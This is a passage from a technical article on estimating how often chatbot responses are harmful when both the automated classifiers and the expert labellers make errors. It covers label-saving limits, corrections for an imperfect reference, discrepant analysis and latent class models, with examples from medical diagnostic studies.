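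Their best-known result is that the saving can't exceed a factor of two if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. They have in mind a new model that is better at a task than the model judging it. In a safety test, success means giving a safe response. If 98% of a chatbot's responses are safe, the running example's classifier is right 94.7% of the time, so the factor-of-two limit applies. If 90% are safe, the classifier is right 93.5% of the time and the condition fails, though the general limit of 1.86 still holds.

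A classifier that usually agrees with experts may not reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful and a classifier flags a random 2%. It agrees with the experts 96% of the time and reports the right rate, but it saves no labels, because the laboratory can't know the rate is right without measuring it with expert labels. In experiments on question-answering and chat benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that automated judging cut the labels needed by more than half only when the best current models judged much weaker ones.

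The limit applies when the responses experts label are drawn at random. A laboratory can do better by using the classifier to choose which responses the experts read. The earlier design, with 126 flagged and 274 unflagged responses, had a standard error a little over 0.9 points. Its 400 labels therefore gave as much precision as nearly 1,000 random ones, more than any estimator could get from a random sample of 400 with this classifier.

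Choi and colleagues asked how often calibrating a judge would need fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs on each benchmark. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes questions about images. It saved the most labels when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking would need 1.45 times as many labels as calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

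These comparisons favor the judge in some ways because they assume unlimited free judgments, the ideal split of calibration labels and no cost for finding wrong answers to label. When Choi and colleagues added the cost of running the judge, at October 2026 prices, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. An expert safety label would easily cost more than $0.09.

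But the comparison also uses Rogan–Gladen, the least precise of the corrections. PPI++ would be at least as precise as direct checking in large samples, so the result of 6 in 56 leaves open whether the other 50 judges were useful. The result does show that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how many labels it will save.

### Putting bounds on the classifier's error rates

With few expert labels, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are very uncertain. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to reduce this uncertainty by limiting the values those two rates can take.

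Their method, *constrained maximum likelihood*, starts with the three unknowns θ, Se and Sp. Each response with an expert label falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

- harmful and flagged: θ Se
- harmful and not flagged: θ(1 − Se)
- harmless and flagged: (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)
- harmless and not flagged: (1 − θ) Sp

The classifier flags a response that has no expert label with probability θ Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). The method multiplies the probabilities of everything the laboratory observed and finds the values of θ, Se and Sp that make the product largest. Without limits on those values, this is the maximum-likelihood fit that Chen and colleagues found to be as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

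Shen and colleagues allow sensitivity and specificity to vary only within 75% credible intervals calculated from the expert labels. If the classifier catches 32 of 40 harmful responses and wrongly flags 18 of 360 harmless ones, sensitivity must lie between roughly 71% and 86%, and specificity between roughly 93% and 96%. These intervals narrow as the laboratory collects more labels. The limits matter when the flagged rate in the large set doesn't match the calibration set, because a fit without them could attribute the mismatch to implausible error rates instead of adjusting the estimated true rate.

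If the laboratory knew both error rates exactly, the standard error in the running example would drop from 1.12 points with PPI++ to 0.43 points. Realistic limits on the error rates provide only part of that gain, and wrong limits introduce a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues analyse this bias for error rates fixed at a single value. When harm is rare, errors in specificity matter more than errors in sensitivity. In the example, fixing specificity 2 points too low would lower the estimated true rate by about 2.2 points, while fixing sensitivity 2 points too high would lower it by only about 0.2 points.

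They tested the method on SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying the safety of chatbot responses, by estimating how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly the improvement expected from 10% more expert labels. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. On comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, the reductions were up to about 9% for the original method and 23% for the grouped version.

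The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved covers only unbiased methods, so these gains don't contradict it. Constrained likelihood is slightly biased but has lower variance. The bias was negligible in these experiments, but the credible intervals are computed from the same labels used for the fit, and the paper's theory doesn't cover that reuse. A 75% interval will also miss the true error rate about a quarter of the time. A laboratory with very few labels might reasonably try constrained likelihood alongside PPI++ and treat a large gap between the two estimates as a reason to collect more labels.

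## What errors in the reference do to a classifier's measured accuracy

The corrections in the previous section treat every expert label as correct. But experts make mistakes, and these distort the classifier's measured sensitivity and specificity. The classifier looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of the experts' errors, but it can look much better than it is if it makes the same errors they do.

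### Independent errors make the classifier look worse

Suppose that 10% of the 10,000 responses are harmful, and that the classifier and the expert each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The expert reads all 10,000 responses, and the two sets of errors are conditionally independent. The table gives expected counts, so some end in a half.

| Marked harmful by | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
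|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 810 | 22.5 | 832.5 |
| Classifier only | 90 | 427.5 | 517.5 |
| Expert only | 90 | 427.5 | 517.5 |
| Neither | 10 | 8,122.5 | 8,132.5 |

The laboratory sees only the last column. The expert marked 1,350 responses harmful and the classifier flagged 832.5 of them, so the classifier's measured sensitivity is 62%. The expert marked 8,650 harmless and the classifier cleared 8,132.5 of them, so its measured specificity is 94%. From these figures, a reader would conclude that the classifier misses more than a third of harmful responses, although it is exactly as accurate as the expert.

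To see where the 62% comes from, let *w* be the share of the expert's "harmful" labels that are wrong. The classifier flags the truly harmful responses at a rate of Se and the others at a rate of 1 − Sp, so

measured sensitivity = (1 − *w*) Se + *w*(1 − Sp) = Se − *w*(Se + Sp − 1).

The measured specificity follows the same rule, with *w* replaced by the share of the expert's "harmless" labels that are wrong. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derive equivalent formulas in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Under conditional independence, the measured sensitivity and specificity of any useful classifier are therefore either correct or too low.

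Because harm is rare, the expert's false alarms distort the classifier's measured accuracy more than the expert's misses do. The expert wrongly marks 5% of 9,000 harmless responses as harmful (450 false alarms) and misses 10% of 1,000 harmful ones (100 misses). The false alarms are a third of all the expert's "harmful" labels, so the classifier's measured sensitivity falls by a third of 0.85, or 28 points. The misses are only about 1% of the "harmless" labels, so its measured specificity falls by 1 point. When harm is common, the expert's misses have the larger effect, and measured specificity falls more than measured sensitivity.

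| True rate | Expert's "harmful" labels that are wrong | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 28% | 95% |
| 10% | 33% | 62% | 94% |
| 50% | 5% | 86% | 87% |
| 90% | 1% | 89% | 54% |

At a true rate of 10%, even a classifier that never erred would have a measured sensitivity of only 67%. If the expert caught every harmful response, the original classifier's measured sensitivity would rise from 62% to just 64%, whereas raising the expert's specificity from 95% to 99% would bring it to 82%. A laboratory that trains its experts to catch more harmful responses, while accepting a few more false alarms, may therefore make its classifier look worse.

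Lim and colleagues describe a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, that researchers discarded because its specificity was 73.1% when measured against bacterial culture. Culture misses many cases, and more than half of the patients in the study probably had the disease, so many of the people with a negative culture were ill. When the blood test correctly identified them, it was marked wrong. A model that allows for errors in culture put the test's specificity at about 95%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the size of the gap is plausible. With one set of the model's estimates (55.4% of patients ill, and culture finding 67.1% of them), the formula above gives a measured specificity of 73%.

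The web tool that Lim and colleagues built also comes with data from three radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The second radiologist had a sensitivity of 52% when scored against the first, compared with 63% in the model. Lim and colleagues attribute the gap to the first radiologist's sensitivity of only 75%. If the readers' errors are independent, the first radiologist must also have raised some false alarms, because a reference that only misses cases leaves the measured sensitivity of other readers unchanged.

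### The corrected rate is the experts' rate

A laboratory might hope that the Rogan–Gladen formula, which converts a flagged rate into a true rate, would repair this. The classifier flags 13.5% of the responses. With the measured sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives

(0.135 + 0.940 − 1) / (0.617 + 0.940 − 1) = 13.5%,

which is the share of responses that the expert marks harmful. The true rate is 10%.

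The corrected rate matches the expert's rate here whatever the classifier's quality. The classifier from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 80%, flags 12.5% of the responses. Measured against this expert, its sensitivity is 55% and its specificity is 94.1%, and the formula again gives 13.5%. These measured values describe how the classifier relates to the expert's labels, so a correction based on them recovers the expert's rate. Prediction-powered inference also recovers that rate.

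Choi and colleagues give the size of the gap in an appendix on imperfect human labels. In the notation used here, with the subscript E for the expert,

experts' rate − true rate = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp_E) − θ(1 − Se_E),

which is 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 percentage points. The number of labels does not appear in this formula. With 400 random expert labels, the 95% interval for the experts' rate would run from about 10.2% to 16.8%, and with 4,000 from about 12.4% to 14.6%. The larger study would report the wrong rate with more confidence.

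The error grows if the laboratory reuses the measured values on a different chatbot, because the measured sensitivity and specificity depend on the true rate, as the table above shows. Rogan–Gladen therefore loses its main advantage, which was that it stays correct when only the true rate changes. If half of a new chatbot's responses are harmful, the classifier flags 47.5% of all responses, and the formula with the old measured values estimates that 75% are harmful. If 2% are harmful, the formula estimates 1.3%.

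### Shared errors make the classifier look better

If the classifier repeats all of the expert's errors, it flags the same 900 harmful responses and the same 450 harmless ones. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are then both 100%, although its true values are still 90% and 95%. A classifier that never erred would score 67% and 99% against the same expert, so the laboratory would choose the worse classifier.

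Most real cases lie in between. Subtil and colleagues show that shared errors add a term to the measured sensitivity:

[θ × (covariance among harmful responses) + (1 − θ) × (covariance among harmless responses)] / (share that the expert marks harmful).

The covariances measure how much the classifier's and the expert's labels vary together among responses with the same true state. Measured specificity increases by the same numerator divided by the share of responses that the expert marks harmless. The next table is based on the assumption that the classifier's and the expert's errors are equally correlated among harmful and harmless responses.

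| Correlation of errors | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.74 | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The classifier's true accuracy is the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.74, the two biases in measured sensitivity happen to cancel, but measured specificity is too high. If a new version of a classifier has higher measured accuracy than the old one, it may therefore make fewer errors, or its errors may only be more correlated with the experts' errors.

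Training can cause a classifier to share the reference's errors. Suppose a laboratory trains its classifier on 5,000 responses labelled by its own annotators and tests it on 400 new ones labelled by the same people. If the annotators mark every mention of a drug dose as harmful, the classifier can learn that habit from the 5,000, and the test will count the resulting labels as correct on the 400. Keeping the 400 out of the training data prevents the classifier from memorising their labels, but it doesn't prevent this. A shared rubric can have the same effect even when the annotators are different, because a language-model judge given the experts' written instructions is also given any mistakes in them.

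The two measures may also react to the same features of the text. Subtil and colleagues note that medical tests err together when they have a similar biological basis, or when both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. In safety work, an expert and a classifier may both catch an explicit recipe for a poison and miss a vague hint that would help someone make one. Choi and colleagues list an answer's format among the known influences on language-model judges. If a neat numbered list also makes nonsense look like working instructions to a tired expert, the expert and the classifier will both flag it.

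The classifier's and the expert's errors can also be negatively correlated. For instance, if the classifier is good at catching dangerous wording and the expert is good at catching implied threats, each tends to catch what the other misses. The classifier's measured accuracy is then even lower than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Correcting for known errors in the reference

If the laboratory knows the expert's sensitivity and specificity, and the expert's and classifier's errors are conditionally independent, it can calculate the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity from the measured values. John Gart and Alfred Buck published formulas for this in 1966, and Maurice Staquet and colleagues published another version in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the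 two versions are equivalent.

Of all double-labelled responses, let *p* be the share that the classifier flags, *r* the share that the expert marks harmful, *b* the share that only the classifier marks harmful, and *c* the share that only the expert does. Staquet's formulas are then

θ = (*r* + Sp_E − 1) / (Se_E + Sp_E − 1)

Se = (*p* Sp_E − *b*) / (*r* + Sp_E − 1)

Sp = [(1 − *p*) Se_E − *c*] / (Se_E − *r*).

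In the example, *p* and *r* are both 0.135, and *b* and *c* are both 0.05175. These values give the correct true rate (0.085/0.85, or 10%), sensitivity (0.0765/0.085, or 90%) and specificity (0.72675/0.765, or 95%).

Hermann Brenner proposed a different correction in 1996. In the form that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues tested, it gives a sensitivity of 47% in this example, further from the truth than the uncorrected 62%. Its formula has the same form as the one for measured sensitivity, but with the measured values in place of the true ones, so it applies the expert's errors a second time.

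The 2021 comparison supported the same conclusion with simulations. The researchers drew 200 samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000, with a true rate of 30% and a reference that was better than the new test, worse, or equally good. Staquet's method was accurate in all three situations, although it needed more than about 200 cases when the new test was better than the reference. Brenner's method did worse than no correction. Both methods failed when the researchers made the two tests' errors positively correlated.

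They also corrected published results. In one dataset, a cell test for precancerous changes was positive for 40 of the 62 patients with a positive biopsy, a measured sensitivity of 65%. Assuming a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91% for the biopsy, they used Staquet's method to get a corrected sensitivity of 89%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 95%. That interval is too narrow because it was calculated as if the biopsy's error rates were known exactly and the corrected figure were a simple proportion. The corrected sensitivity would be 75% if the biopsy's specificity were 95%, and 114% if the specificity were 87%.

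### When the corrections give impossible values

Staquet's formulas can produce rates below zero or above 100%. This happens when the observed labels conflict with the error rates the laboratory assumed for its experts.

| Impossible result | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| True rate below 0% | Experts mark fewer responses harmful than their false-alarm rate alone would produce |
| True rate above 100% | Experts mark a larger share harmful than their sensitivity |
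| Sensitivity above 100% | Among responses the classifier cleared, experts mark fewer harmful than their false-alarm rate would produce |
| Specificity above 100% | Among responses the classifier flagged, experts clear fewer than their miss rate would produce |

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found impossible corrected values in a dental study that used visual inspection as the reference. Earlier research had estimated the sensitivity of visual inspection for early decay at 79.6%, but the examiner marked 92% of the teeth as decayed, so the correction gives a true decay rate of 120%. The borrowed estimate evidently did not fit this examiner or these teeth. For deeper decay, the corrected sensitivities of two devices were 104% and 109%. One device found no deeper decay in 348 teeth, and an examiner with the assumed false-alarm rate of 0.5% would be expected to wrongly mark between one and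 two of them as decayed. The examiner marked none, and that small difference was enough to push the device's corrected sensitivity above 100%.

Chance produces such results most often when harm is very rare or very common. In the simulations, this happened mainly at true rates below 10% or above 90%. At true rates of 1% and 2%, the average corrected sensitivity was in the trillions, presumably because the denominator was almost zero in some samples. For the running example with a true rate of 2% and 400 expert labels, about one calibration set in ten would give a corrected true rate of zero or less.

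Shared errors are the other common cause of impossible values. In the main example, a correlation of 0.1 between the classifier's and the expert's errors raises the corrected sensitivity from 90% to 96%. Above a correlation of about 0.16 it exceeds 100%, and for a classifier that copies the expert it is 151%. An impossible value in a large sample therefore suggests that the errors are correlated, although Umemneku Chikere and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove it. A plausible value can also be wrong, as the 96% is here. Brenner's formula never gives an impossible value, because it is a weighted average of proportions, but its result can still be wrong.

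A laboratory can also use these conditions to test an assumption about its reference. Of the 500 outputs from *SARSteer*, the classifier cleared 274, and the reference marked 3 of those 274 harmful. A reference with a specificity of 97% and errors independent of the classifier's would have marked about 8. The reference either raises fewer false alarms than that or makes some of the same errors as the classifier.

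Small errors in the reference also affect the corrected rate. Suppose the *SARSteer* reference labels no harmless output as harmful but misses 5% of harmful outputs. The classifier's corrected specificity is then 89.0% instead of 86.3%. If the classifier flags 15% of new outputs, the estimated true rate of harmful outputs is 4.6%, about three times the 1.5% calculated in the previous section by assuming the reference had no errors.

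### The matrix version, and where the experts' error rates come from

The October 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues sets out the correction as a matrix equation. In the notation used here,

| Observed share | | From harmful responses | | From harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark harmful | = | Se_E × (θ Se) | + | (1 − Sp_E) × [(1 − θ)(1 − Sp)] |
| Classifier only | = | (1 − Se_E) × (θ Se) | + | Sp_E × [(1 − θ)(1 − Sp)] |

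The expert's four rates form the matrix. The two unknowns are the share of all responses that are harmful and flagged, θ Se, and the share that are harmless and flagged, (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). With observed shares of 0.08325 and 0.05175, the solution is 0.09 and 0.045. Dividing 0.09 by the true harmful share of 0.10 gives a sensitivity of 90%, and dividing 0.045 by the harmless share of 0.90 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

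This is Staquet's correction in another form, so it gives the same impossible values in the same circumstances. It requires conditional independence, and it has no unique solution if the expert is equally likely to mark harmful and harmless responses as harmful. Choi and colleagues present it as theory and do not test it on real human labels.

Every version of the correction requires the expert's error rates. The laboratory could estimate them by checking some responses with a more reliable process and comparing the experts' labels with the results. Choi and colleagues show that the uncertainty of these estimates carries over to the corrected rate, and that more ordinary expert labels can't reduce it. If the laboratory checks 100 random responses this way and 10 are harmful, the corrected estimate of the share of harmful responses has a standard error of at least 2.7 percentage points, however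 many ordinary labels the laboratory collects. With 400 ordinary labels, the standard error is about 3.3 points. Simply using the share of harmful responses among the 100 checked would give a standard error of 3.0 points, so the correction is not worth making at this sample size.

Borrowed error rates avoid this cost but may not fit, as the dental study showed. If the laboratory has only a rough idea of its experts' error rates, it can still report a range. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), mentions one correction method that gives upper and lower bounds for sensitivity and specificity instead of single values. Some models estimate the reference's error rates from the labels themselves, but they need more measures or more assumptions.

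### Building a better reference

Instead of correcting for the experts' errors, the laboratory can reduce them by using a panel or by combining several labels under a fixed rule, which medical researchers call a *composite reference*. The table shows what the same classifier's measured accuracy would be against different references at a true rate of 10%. Each expert has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and all errors are independent.

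| Reference | Share marked harmful | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 13.5% | 62% | 94% |
| Two experts, harmful if either says so | 18.7% | 50% | 95% |
| Two experts, harmful only if both say so | 8.3% | 88% | 93% |
| Majority of three experts | 10.4% | 85% | 95% |
| Senior reviewer (sensitivity 97%, specificity 99%) | 10.6% | 83% | 95% |
| No errors | 10.0% | 90% | 95% |

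A cautious laboratory might count a response as harmful if either expert objects. That rule catches nearly all harm but combines both experts' false alarms, which makes it the worst choice in the table when harm is rare. Requiring both experts to agree gives the best measured sensitivity but underestimates the true rate of harm. Taking the majority of three experts does well on every measure, at three times the cost of using one. Subtil and colleagues advise choosing the rule based on what is already known about the components being combined. If one component almost never raises a false alarm, such as a test that runs code and detects that it deletes files, then counting a response as harmful when either component flags it adds few errors.

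These gains shrink or disappear when the experts share errors, as with the pharmacy responses earlier. A panel that discusses each case may correct an oversight that one member notices, but not a mistake in the rubric.

*Adjudication*, in which a further reviewer settles the label, is safest when the reviewer reads every response in the calibration set without seeing the classifier's output. The senior reviewer in the table mislabels only 1.2% of responses, yet the classifier's sensitivity measured against those labels is still 7 points too low. Better references shrink the bias considerably, but when harm is rare, even a few false alarms in the reference leave a noticeable bias.

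The classifier under test must not contribute to the reference. The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues advises leaving the new test out of any composite reference, but this can be hard when no trusted reference exists. *Investigation of the performance of serological assays used for Lyme disease testing* judged several blood tests against the consensus of those same tests, and the researchers concede that this may have artificially improved or worsened some tests' results. A safety team does much the same when it reports the accuracy of each of five judge models using their majority verdict as the truth.

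### Re-examining only the disagreements

Adjudicating every response is expensive, so evaluators often send only the disagreements to another reviewer and accept the agreements as correct. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis*. In the main example, it would cut the reviewer's work from 10,000 responses to 1,035.

Having a reviewer recheck only the responses on which the classifier and the expert disagree can never lower the classifier's score. If the reviewer sides with the classifier, a false alarm becomes a correct flag, or a miss becomes a correct clearance. If the reviewer sides with the expert, the score stays the same. The score could fall only if the reviewer rechecked responses on which the classifier and the expert agreed and found that both were wrong.

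The table gives the classifier's measured sensitivity and specificity after different people have settled the disagreements.

| Who settles the disagreements | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62%, 94% | 81%, 97% |
| A coin toss | 81%, 97% | 90%, 99% |
| A second, independent expert | 90%, 95% | 96%, 98% |
| A reviewer who is never wrong | 91%, 95% | 96%, 98% |
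| True values | 90%, 95% | 90%, 95% |

When errors are independent, settling disagreements by coin toss raises measured sensitivity by 19 points, even though a coin toss contains no information about harm. A rise after discrepant analysis is therefore no evidence that the classifier was right. With correlated errors, even a perfect reviewer leaves measured sensitivity 6 points too high, because the false alarms and misses that the classifier shares with the first expert are still counted as correct.

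With independent errors, though, discrepant analysis comes close to the truth in this example. Having a second expert settle disagreements between the first expert and the classifier amounts to a majority vote among the three. The improvement in the reference roughly offsets the bias from including the classifier's vote. Subtil and colleagues likewise say that the method is preferable in some scenarios, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Most of the literature is against it. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias is usually upwards, and Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes the claim that the bias is small for specificity, at least. The objection is strongest for safety classifiers, which usually read the same text as the experts and may have learned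 from their labels.

*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, which compared a new test for two bacteria with existing methods, shows how good results can look after disagreements are re-tested. For one of the bacteria, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, the new test was positive for 10 of 11 positive specimens and negative for 45 of 47 negative ones. After another test settled the three disagreements, the new test's sensitivity and specificity were both 100%. The counts are also inconsistent, because the new test had 12 positive results before the re-testing and 14 after it. A different test can't change that number, so something else must also have changed.

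*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a 2026 study, better handled disagreements between a new system and an established one. A third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 cases and with the established one in 31. The researchers reported these findings but did not use them to change any of the original results, because they had run the third test only on disagreements and it could also be wrong.

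Until a laboratory has a better reference, it can at least label its figures correctly. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms *positive agreement* and *negative agreement* when the reference is imperfect and nobody has calibrated the new test against the reference's known performance. In the main example, the laboratory would report that the classifier flagged 62% of the responses that an expert marked harmful, but would not call this figure the classifier's sensitivity.

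Re-examining some of the agreements as well can reduce the bias of discrepant analysis. The 2019 review describes such versions and says it is not yet clear whether they remove enough of the bias. Of the 400 double-labelled responses in the main example, the two measures would both mark about 33 harmful, disagree on 41, and both clear about 325. A reviewer could read all of the first two groups and a random 65 of the third, counting each of the 65 as five. This catches the shared false alarms, but shared misses are harder to find. With errors correlated at 0.5, only about 1 in 150 of the responses that both measures cleared is harmful, so the 65 would often contain none, and the measured sensitivity would then still be about 95% instead of 90%.

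## Estimating every rater's error rates without a trusted reference

The corrections in the previous section require the experts' sensitivity and specificity from an outside source. *Latent class analysis* estimates them from the labels themselves, together with the classifier's error rates and the true rate. It treats the true state as an unobserved, or latent, class and every measure, human or automated, as a fallible rater, so no rater serves as the reference. The laboratory needs more raters or more than one population of responses, and it must make an assumption about how the raters' errors are related.

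### The model

Suppose two experts and the classifier each label all 10,000 responses, and their errors are conditionally independent. The probability that a response receives a particular set of labels is then

P(labels) = θ*A* + (1 − θ)*B*.

*A* is the probability of those labels for a harmful response. It is the product of Se for each rater who marked the response harmful and 1 − Se for each who did not. *B* is the probability of those labels for a harmless response, which is the product of 1 − Sp for each rater who marked it harmful and Sp for each who did not. The product of P(labels) over all the responses is the *likelihood*, and the method searches for the true rate and error rates that make it largest.

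In the next table, the true rate of harmful responses is 10%, sensitivity is 90% for both experts and 80% for the classifier, and specificity is 95% for all three. For example, the probability that both experts mark a response harmful and the classifier clears it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 1.83%.

| Marked harmful by | Responses | Chance that the response is harmful |
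|---|---|---|
| All three | 649 | 99.8% |
| Both experts only | 183 | 88% |
| One expert and the classifier | 187 | 77% |
| One expert only | 848 | 4% |
| Classifier only | 414 | 2% |
| Nobody | 7,718 | 0.03% |

The laboratory sees only the labels and has to work back to everything else.

### The Dawid–Skene steps

If the laboratory knew the true states, it could find each rater's error rates by counting. If it knew the error rates, it could calculate the last column of the table. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, alternated between the two to study errors in patients' records:

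1. Give each response a provisional probability of being harmful, such as 1 if most raters marked it harmful and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate the true rate as the average of these probabilities. Estimate a rater's sensitivity by adding up the probabilities of the responses that the rater marked harmful and dividing by the sum for all responses. For specificity, do the same with the probabilities of being harmless and the responses the rater cleared. (This is the *maximisation* step.)
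3. Use the new estimates to recalculate each response's probability of being harmful, which is θ*A* / [θ*A* + (1 − θ)*B*]. (This is the *expectation* step.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the example, a majority vote marks 1,019 responses harmful, which gives first estimates of 10.2% for the true rate of harm, 91% for the experts' sensitivities, and 82% for the classifier's. Step 3 lowers the probability of harm from 100% to 89% for responses that only the two experts marked harmful, and raises it from 0% to 4% for those that only one expert marked harmful. Further rounds bring the estimates to the correct values.

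Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so analysts usually run it from many starting points. It also works with more than two categories. According to *data coding models*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, it extends easily to raters who each label only some items. Researchers now use it on panels of language-model judges, as in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026).

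Suppose about 40 of 400 responses are harmful. Even if we knew which ones, our estimate of an expert's sensitivity would have a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Latent class analysis gives a less precise estimate because it also has to infer which responses are harmful.

### Counting what the labels can determine

Two raters can produce four combinations of labels. The four shares add up to 1, so the laboratory observes only three free proportions, but it has to estimate five unknowns, which are the true rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. That is why the 400 double-labelled responses at the start were consistent with perfect experts, with a perfect classifier, and with errors on both sides.

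| Design | Free proportions | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 15 | 9 |

All four counts of unknowns assume conditional independence. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) introduced the two-population design. This design also requires each test to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, as *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) explains. The true rates must differ between the populations, or the second adds no new information. With three raters, each must do better or worse than chance. A judge that flags at random adds no information about the other two, even though there are still seven equations for seven unknowns.

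Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated true rates of tuberculosis were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis. Those patients come from the same published study as the sanatorium data, so the check may not be fully independent. Hui and Walter also consider it reasonable to assume independent errors when tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests don't fit that description well.

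A safety laboratory could use one chatbot with safety training and one without as its two populations. The weak point is the assumption that each rater has the same error rates on both chatbots. This assumption can also fail when a laboratory reuses a calibration set on a new chatbot. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about judges of AI agents.

Suppose the true rates are 10% and 50%, and the expert has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both groups. The classifier's specificity is also 95%, but its sensitivity is 90% for the first chatbot and 70% for the second. The Hui–Walter model fits the resulting labels exactly, but it estimates true rates of 13.6% and 52% and an expert specificity of 98.5%. It estimates the classifier's sensitivity at 67.5%, lower than the real figure for either chatbot. Because the model uses all six proportions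 to estimate six unknowns, no data remain to check whether it is wrong.

### Deciding which class means "harmful"

Swapping the names of the classes in any solution gives another solution that fits the labels equally well. In the table of three raters, the swapped solution is that 90% of responses are harmful, the experts have a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 10%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 20%.

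The laboratory has to use outside knowledge to rule out one of them. Hui and Walter suggest requiring the standard test's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* instead chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote. That rule would fail if most judges systematically called harmful responses harmless.

Even a correctly named class may not correspond to harm, because the model finds whichever hidden division best explains the correlations among the labels. If several judges react to an alarming tone, the class may be closer to "alarming" than to "harmful under the rubric". Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, stress that all the tests must measure the same underlying state. The laboratory should therefore read some of the responses that the model places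 in each class.

### Shared errors make the worse raters look better

With three raters, the estimates follow explicit formulas, which Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived. They rest on the covariances between pairs of raters. If *J*₁ is the first rater's Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), then under conditional independence

θ(1 − θ)*J*₁² = Cov(1, 2) Cov(1, 3) / Cov(2, 3).

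A rater whose labels correlate strongly with the others' gets a high estimated accuracy, because the model attributes all of that correlation to the true state, including any that comes from shared mistakes.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 responses are harmful. Two classifiers are each right 80% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, and they always give the same label. An expert, whose errors are independent of the classifiers' errors, is right 90% of the time.

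| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers: harmful | 370 | 130 |
| Both classifiers: harmless | 130 | 370 |

The independence model fits these counts exactly when it estimates that both classifiers are 100% accurate and the expert is 74% accurate. Because the classifiers never disagree with each other, the model attributes all 260 of their disagreements with the expert to expert error, although the classifiers are wrong in 180 of them. Collecting more responses would only make the laboratory more confident in these incorrect estimates.

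This can happen even when the classifiers differ. The table below shows what the model would estimate if their errors were only partly correlated.

| Correlation between the classifiers' errors | Estimated accuracy of classifiers | Estimated accuracy of expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 74% |

Once the correlation passes about 0.19, the model ranks the classifiers above the expert. Such correlations are plausible for judges trained on similar data, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* argues that safety judges tend to fail on the same items.

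When harm is rare, shared errors also distort the estimate of the true rate. If the laboratory runs two copies of the classifier from the first table alongside one expert, the model estimates a true rate of 12.5%, which is the classifier's flagged rate, and an expert sensitivity of 59% instead of 90%.

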